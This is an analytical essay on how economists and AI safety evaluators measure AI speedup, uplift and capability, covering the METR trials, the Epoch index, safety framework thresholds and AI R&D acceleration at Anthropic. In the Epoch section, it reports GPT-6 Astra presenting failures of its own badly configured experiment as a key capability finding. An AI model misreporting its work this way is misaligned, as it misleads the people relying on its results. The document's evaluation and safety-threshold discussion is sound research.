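On the flatter slope, AI helps more with a ten-hour task than with a one-hour task, but the advantage levels off for longer tasks. On the steeper slope, AI helps least with the longest tasks. The calculation favours long tasks because it allows only 15 minutes to explain a task and check the result, which is too little for a 100-hour project. To tell whether AI will save a larger share of the time on a long task, an economist also needs to know the slope for that kind of work and how much is lost when AI fails.

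### Hard tasks and skilled workers

Human completion time also depends on who does the task. Suppose a customer's problem takes a new support agent 30 minutes and an experienced one 20, and either can solve it in 18 minutes with AI. The speedup is 1.7 for the new agent and 1.1 for the experienced one. AI can therefore help unskilled workers most and still save the most time on hard tasks, so a finding about which workers benefit most is not evidence about which tasks do.

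Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied differences between workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). They followed 5,179 customer support agents at a large software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained very little. The assistant seems to have passed on some of what the best agents knew.

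The agents in that study all did the same kind of job, so its result is about differences between workers, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that AI helps with easy work. Anthropic's chart compares different tasks, but those tasks come from different people, and someone who writes college-level prompts may also be better at using AI.

Anthropic's March 2026 report found that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks, and that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. PPC Land reports that this gap in success remained after Anthropic controlled for task type, model, country and use case. So if experienced users do more of the college-level work, part of the 66% success rate on that work is due to their skill. If the same people attempted every task, success rates would probably fall faster as the schooling required rose.

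### When similar tasks have opposite results

Experiments can hold the task or the worker fixed, although the best-known ones used models that are now very old. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consulting tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly chose who could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks they expected GPT-4 to do well, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and received quality scores more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average in an earlier test improved more than those above average (43% against 17%).

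The researchers also chose a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with clues from interviews, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on either side of it.

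Schooling or human completion time would not have separated these tasks well, since the same highly educated consultants did all of them in a few hours. Current models could probably do the spreadsheet task, but the experiment still shows that a failure can do more harm than wasting the time needed to redo the work. The formulas above assume that people notice when the AI is wrong, but many of these consultants accepted the wrong answer.

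### Developers who expected to be faster

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 repairs and improvements to open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed after the trial that it had cut it by 20%.

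The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The mistaken estimates are still relevant, because professionals judging their own time on familiar work got the direction wrong, and surveys of current users rely on the same kind of judgment. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported change in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR thinks there are tentative reasons to doubt answers this high.

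To find out whether newer tools had changed the result, METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. It had 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks, and 10 of the developers had taken part in the first trial:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of them in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
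| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the new intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because METR might have told them to do those tasks without AI.

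One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. This selection leaves out long tasks with large speedups. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 2 hours either way, and the other half take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first kind, the measured speedup is 1. For all the tasks together, it is 22/4, or 5.5.

Several developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect.

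Conversation data have the opposite bias, toward tasks that people think AI will help with. A speedup by a factor of 12 in conversations and one of 1.2 or less in a trial therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, and neither figure describes the average task in a working week.

### One task and two models

One of METR's ideas for replacing the trial was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing AI model) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

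This design avoids two problems of the earlier trials, since nobody has to work without AI or gets to choose which tasks to submit. But it compares two models, so it doesn't measure speedup relative to working by hand. The result also depends on which level of performance the researchers choose as the threshold. If Fable 5's advantage came mainly from difficult late improvements, the ratio would be smaller for the level that Opus 4.6 users reached after two hours.

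An experiment with a single task also can't show how speedup changes with difficulty. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with tasks of different lengths, which would be expensive but would test the claim directly.

Some evidence suggests that a better model helps much less with ordinary work. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users went back to the older Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared 297 affected software developers with 8,908 others. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article about Hua's paper, reports that access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that developers merged into their projects within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero.

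Merging is a poor measure of speed, because a developer who finishes the same work in half the time has the same merge rate. But Hua also suggests an explanation based on difficulty, that most of the tasks developers give to agents may already be within the older model's ability. A better model saves time when the older one would have failed or needed a lot of help, so there is little to gain on a routine repair that both models get right. METR's task left more room for gains because there was nearly always some further improvement to find.

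### People change what they work on

AI also changes which tasks people do. METR's note *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that they can differ substantially.

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week. Without AI, 30 hours go to meetings and interviews, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10 go to making charts, which AI speeds up tenfold. With AI, the same work would take 31 hours, a speedup of 1.3. But now that charts are quicker to make, the analyst spends 25 hours on meetings and interviews and 15 on charts. Without AI, this new week's work would have taken 25 + 150 = 175 hours, so the speedup on the new tasks is 4.4. Nobody would have paid for 150 hours of chart-making, so the value of the analyst's work has risen by much less than a factor of 4.4.

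Anthropic's speedups are of the second kind, because its data contain only tasks that people chose to do with AI. They are based on how long this work would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have done it that way. A similar problem affects counts of output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large effect, but the minimum it establishes is much lower than eightfold.

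### From speedups to national productivity

Errors about which tasks AI speeds up carry over into forecasts for whole economies. Appel and colleagues combine their speedups using Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how a productivity gain in one activity affects total output. In their version,

total gain = Σ (share of wages × ln(speedup)),

where the sum runs over all tasks and any task without data counts as unchanged. They assume that the gain arrives over ten years and that firms invest more as workers become more productive. The result is an increase in US labour productivity growth of 1.8 percentage points a year, which Anthropic describes as roughly double the trend rate. Occupations with larger payrolls count for more, and so do tasks that take up more of a worker's time, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* explains in its account of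 the original 2025 estimate.

Because the contribution depends on the logarithm of the speedup, the difference between a speedup of 9 and one of 12 matters fairly little. Tasks worth 5% of wages contribute 0.05 × ln(9) = 0.110 at a speedup of 9 and 0.124 at a speedup of 12, only 13% more. Doubling their share of wages would double their contribution.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on which tasks are included. Appel and colleagues include only tasks with at least 200 of the million conversations (0.02%). They chose this cut-off because it reproduces the 1.8 points a year from Anthropic's earlier study, which had a smaller sample, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent support for that estimate. If they include every task with at least 15 conversations (0.0015%), the estimate rises to about 5 points a year. A task that rare probably hasn't changed much across the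 economy, but the data don't establish that 0.02% is the right cut-off.

When Appel and colleagues account for failures by multiplying each task's gain by its success rate, their estimate of what AI adds to annual productivity growth falls from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for business use. Even one extra point a year would bring productivity growth back to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

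They defend this adjustment by treating each task as a set of smaller ones. If AI works on two thirds of the parts, and the worker uses it only on those, then two thirds of the gain is about right. But that requires workers to know in advance where AI will fail, and neither the consultants nor METR's developers judged this well. If people discovered each failure afterwards and redid the whole task, the average Claude.ai speedup would drop from 12 times to 2.4 times. Applying that drop to the whole estimate would reduce it from 1.8 points to roughly 0.6. This calculation is crude because it uses averages, but it shows that how failures are treated can affect the estimate as much as the speedups do.

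Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can also hold back the rest of a job. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. Appel and colleagues model this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The speedup for a whole occupation is

S = (Σ wᵢ sᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where wᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes and sᵢ is its speedup. Suppose AI speeds up half of a job ninefold and leaves the other half unchanged. With σ = 0.5, the occupation's speedup is 1.8, the same as from simply adding up the hours. It is 3 when σ approaches 1, the case in the main estimate, and 3.7 with σ = 1.5, when workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up.

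Setting σ to 0.5 lowers the economy-wide estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 after allowing for failures. Setting it to 1.5 raises the estimate to between 2.2 and 2.6 before allowing for failures. Reliability matters less when other tasks are the bottleneck, because a few more successes on tasks that are already fast save little total time.

### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

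The economist Daron Acemoglu arrived at a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which Anthropic cites as an example of a modest forecast. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and reduce their total cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. (This is total factor productivity, which leaves out the effect of extra investment, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure.)

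Acemoglu then divided the tasks into those that are easy for AI to learn and those that are hard. An easy task has a clear link between an action and its result, and an objective measure of success. A hard task depends on context and has no such measure, so AI has little to learn from. Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings came from experiments on easy tasks, including the customer support study. He assumed smaller savings on the hard tasks, which lowered the total to less than 0.53%.

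AI is less useful for harder tasks in Acemoglu's forecast but more useful for them in Anthropic's chart. Both can be right because they define difficulty differently. Writing a program that has to pass a set of tests takes a lot of schooling, but it is easy by Acemoglu's definition. Calming an angry tenant is hard by that definition, even though it takes little schooling, because the right words depend on the person and nobody scores the result.

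Acemoglu's definition is closer to what makes tasks hard for AI, and models are still weaker at open-ended work that depends on judgment. But his numbers are out of date because they are based on tools from before 2024. He assumes that AI reduces labour costs by about 27% on the tasks it affects, equivalent to a 1.4x speedup.

Newer economic models often don't rely on a single speedup. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes several possible paths of AI capabilities as given and calculates what each would mean for output, wages and unemployment. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that people use AI for only 4% of tasks in that scenario, and that GDP is 1.6% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. Using several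 scenarios is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but which tasks AI can speed up becomes an assumption of the model.

### How each proxy changes the answer

Scores built on occupational databases suggest different answers. Tasks are labeled as exposed if AI is expected to speed them up a lot, so if the labels are right, AI speeds up exposed work by definition. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga set a limit on how cognitively demanding a task AI can handle, which implies that AI helps most with less demanding desk work. This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's result, but Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga chose the limit themselves and didn't measure speedups.

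Scientists follow up more on requests rated as needing more expertise, which also counts against Anthropic's result. But they may do so because the stakes are higher, or because they know enough to notice mistakes they would miss elsewhere.

| Proxy | Which work AI seems to speed up most | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Required education | College-level work, with a speedup of 12 against 9 for high-school-level work | Task length, since demanding requests may simply be longer |
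| Database scores | Desk work that doesn't need a specialist | The scores already contain a judgment about what AI can do |
| Human completion time | Long tasks, unless success falls steeply with length | Human time is also the numerator of the speedup |
| Ratings of expertise | Work that needs less expertise, because people check it less | How much people check also depends on the stakes and on their own skill |

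## How do these proxies relate to the measures used in AI safety evaluations?

Safety evaluators also use expertise, human completion time and expert ratings, but to judge danger instead of time saved. They want to know whether a model lets people do something dangerous that they couldn't do before, and they also track how much AI speeds up AI research. A result for one purpose can be badly misleading if used for the other.

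### Expertise in the developers' frameworks

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, these thresholds depend largely on who the model could help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) places a model at the High level if it can meaningfully help someone with a "basic relevant technical background" create a known threat. A model can reach the higher Critical level by enabling an expert to create a new and highly dangerous threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September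 2025) refers to "low to medium resourced actors", so money and equipment matter as well as knowledge.

Economists who use required education as a proxy rate the task itself, while AI safety frameworks compare what the task requires with what a person already has. Suppose a harmless laboratory procedure normally requires five years of training. One model halves the time a trained technician needs for it, and another lets a first-year student do it in a week. The first model has a speedup of 2. A safety evaluator would worry much more about the second, but it has no speedup in the usual sense, because the student could never have finished without AI and so there is no unaided completion time to divide by.

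In Autor and Thompson's model, expert tasks keep people who lack the expertise out of an occupation. When the work is dangerous, this barrier also protects the public, and AI safety frameworks are meant to detect when AI lowers it.

The thresholds for AI research use several different units. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026:

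| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Speed of progress |
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Seniority |
| OpenAI, one test for Critical | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speed of progress |
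| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Cost |

OpenAI also set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and defines such an intern partly by human completion time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached this goal.

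Evaluators can't test for "mid-career" ability directly, so they have to choose tasks that a mid-career engineer could do and a junior one couldn't, and decide how many a model must complete. They use the proxies at this step. Two evaluators could apply the same threshold and reach different verdicts because they chose different tasks.

### Experience levels and graded plans

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses both expertise and length to measure task difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) sorts cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models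 could complete unassisted, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months.

These figures are a year old and understate what current models can do. Reporting both measures is still a good idea, because tasks that require more experience don't always take longer. A specialist might need a decade of practice to recognise a subtle flaw and ten minutes to confirm it, while an apprentice might spend two days checking hundreds of machines against a list. The apprentice's job would count as harder on a time horizon measured in hours.

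Uplift trials, in which one group works with a model and a control group works without it, also use expert ratings. In a biological risk trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, specialists scored both groups' written plans against a rubric. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and those without it 25%, which Anthropic described as an uplift of about 2.5 times.

That 2.5 is a ratio of marks, so it can't be compared with a speedup of 2.5. It also depends on the rubric. If the specialists had added easy items that increased the total marks by half, and everyone had got them right, the averages would have been 75% and 50% and the uplift only 1.5, even though the participants' knowledge would have been the same. A written plan also doesn't show that its author has the manual skill to carry it out, just as required education doesn't capture the manual skill in electricians' work.

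### The most a model can do, and what it usually does

Safety evaluations try to find the most a model can do. Before its main test, METR runs the model on a smaller set of tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it checks that the model was allowed enough text to work with. Economic studies mostly observe what people get from a model on tasks they chose themselves, and few of those people prepare this carefully.

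Safety evaluators want an upper limit on what a model can do because it lets them rule out some dangers. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit. It didn't get one because the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed background trends and information from Anthropic to support that judgment. An economist can use an average even if the hardest tasks are too easy, but a safety evaluator then loses the upper limit, which is the main result.

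The two fields also need different success rates. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds at a task 50% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If a danger requires only one success, this model may therefore be almost as worrying as one that never fails. But if a payroll clerk used the same model to prepare 200 payslips, about 100 of them would be wrong. Even with a 99% chance of getting each payslip right, the chance that all 200 are right is only 13%.

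Repeated attempts help an attacker much less if a model tends to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, as models did in METR's tests. The attacker may also be unable to tell which attempt worked, or may lose the chance to try again if others notice a failure. A long plan in which every step has to work needs high reliability, as payroll does. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable warning sign for some dangers but overstates others.

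OpenAI's reports on its own research illustrate the difference between what a model can do and what it usually does. According to the September report, its system can complete some tasks that take a person a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. These results are compatible because an agent can complete some three-day tasks and still fail more than half of the three-hour ones, especially if the long tasks are well defined and the short ones aren't.

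### An index without human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the logic of item response theory, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. In the version Epoch launched in October 2025, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)),

where σ is the logistic function, Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch fits all three to published scores, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

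The method can compare models that never took the same tests. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 3, both with α = 1. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A newer model that took only the hard benchmark and scored 50% must have a capability of 3, so the index predicts that it would score 95% on the easy one. But some models must have taken both benchmarks, or their difficulties couldn't be placed on the same scale.

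The formula doesn't include human effort, so a benchmark counts as hard if AI models do badly on it, however long it would take a person. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

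A capability index covers only what its benchmarks test, so Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which models did regular Epoch tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results against rubrics based on what it expects of employees, where a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

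In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores.

A failure from October helps explain how a model can lead the index and still fail at the job. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most benchmarks don't test for this kind of mistake, because the model is given a finished question and doesn't have to set up an experiment. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because the items it missed may be the hardest ones.

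The test understates AI's usefulness in one respect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes it much less surprising that no model passes the rest. Removing the chart task makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but an economist would want to keep it because that is where AI saves time.

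The same gap appears when researchers convert the index into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares ECI-based estimates of METR's 80% horizon with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

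Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. The comparison does show that a benchmark horizon of more than a day does not mean an agent will complete 80% of day-long office assignments. But part of the gap could come from assignments that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a curve with β = 1, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If 15% of real assignments are impossible, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon at that success rate is only seven and a half minutes. The impossible assignments therefore cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length even though the model is the same, and they distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

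### Tasks that need judgment

Some of the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update resemble the less well-defined parts of AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of useful designs, unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the two statements cover different models. Either way, models seem to be improving, but it is hard to measure how fast from expert ratings like these, because a doubling time can't be calculated from a move from "below" to "borderline".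 METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

METR had seen related weaknesses in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information on an open-ended research task. METR also found in earlier work that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of having a program check it. For example, code might pass a program's tests but be too disorganised for a colleague to maintain.

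Human completion time is a weak proxy for the difficulty of work such as choosing experiments. One researcher might choose a good experiment in ten minutes, while another might spend a week and choose a bad one. METR's usual method would use only the successful attempt's time and record this as a ten-minute task, even though most people might fail it however long they had. For such tasks, the share of qualified people who succeed within a fixed time would be a better measure of difficulty than the average time of those who succeed.

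The philosophical task has a different limitation. METR has used LMCA, a set of rated conceptual arguments, in its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A model does well on this kind of test if its scores resemble human ratings, so the test measures agreement with the raters, who could be wrong. Employers face the same problem when they judge whether a memo is sensible, though usually only one person judges it.

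### Is AI accelerating research at Anthropic?

METR has increasingly had to rely on evidence other than its own tasks. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. Later that month, METR (2026) ran Opus 5.5 on five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

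Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic. They saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, which comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

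| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The figure is lower when other developers are included, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

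Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that Anthropic's internal models make that conclusion untenable. Outsiders who use only public scores may therefore notice an acceleration late.

The estimate also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI capability has this property. If a company's score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, but each of the later points represents half as much improvement, progress hasn't accelerated. Epoch's scaling doesn't solve this, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio between the two gains unchanged. The benchmarks also cover some skills far better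 than others. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers easily, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

Even a perfect index couldn't identify what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. The pace is 1.9 times its old level, so if the 80% figure is taken literally, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

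Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how one reads the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", but in its later filing to go public it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, because progress is about twice as fast and AI is a plausible cause. If AI has to account for the whole factor of two, METR's central guess is below the threshold. The index has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold under either reading.

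Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold. Its public August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

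Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is very important for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. METR also says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the disagreement.

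METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In its September report, OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind counts of code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks, so a doubling in either count isn't enough evidence that progress has doubled.

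### What the two fields could borrow from each other

Economic data could show safety evaluators how models perform across a wider range of work than their tests cover. If models began to do well in laboratory occupations or in managing other people's work, usage data might show it before anyone had built a test. These data also reflect vague instructions, missing files and users who accept wrong answers, as many of the Boston consultants did. A safety test that leaves these out can overestimate what a model would achieve in practice.

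But usage data are poorly suited to assessing rare dangers. If one conversation in ten million involved a serious attempt at misuse, a sample of a million would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. People who intend misuse may also avoid services that keep records, or split their requests so that each looks harmless. And a skilled person who prepares the model as carefully as METR does may succeed even if the average success rate in ordinary use is low.

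Economists could gain more from the exchange, because safety evaluators have measured human times and fixed tasks that every model attempts, the two things usage studies most lack. Economists could use them to test Anthropic's result that AI speeds up college-level work more than high-school-level work. Researchers could choose 200 tasks from a range of occupations and label each by expertise and length, with short and long tasks at every level of expertise. For each task, one person would work without AI and another would work with it. At the average of about three hours per attempt in METR's 2025 study, the 400 attempts would take around 1,200 hours, about half of what METR used. If the larger speedup for college-level work disappeared among tasks of equal length, task length would explain Anthropic's result.

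The set would also need ordinary tasks that models already do well, such as preparing invoices. Safety evaluators have good reason to discard these tasks, since repeated success on them doesn't help measure danger, but much of AI's economic value may come from such work.
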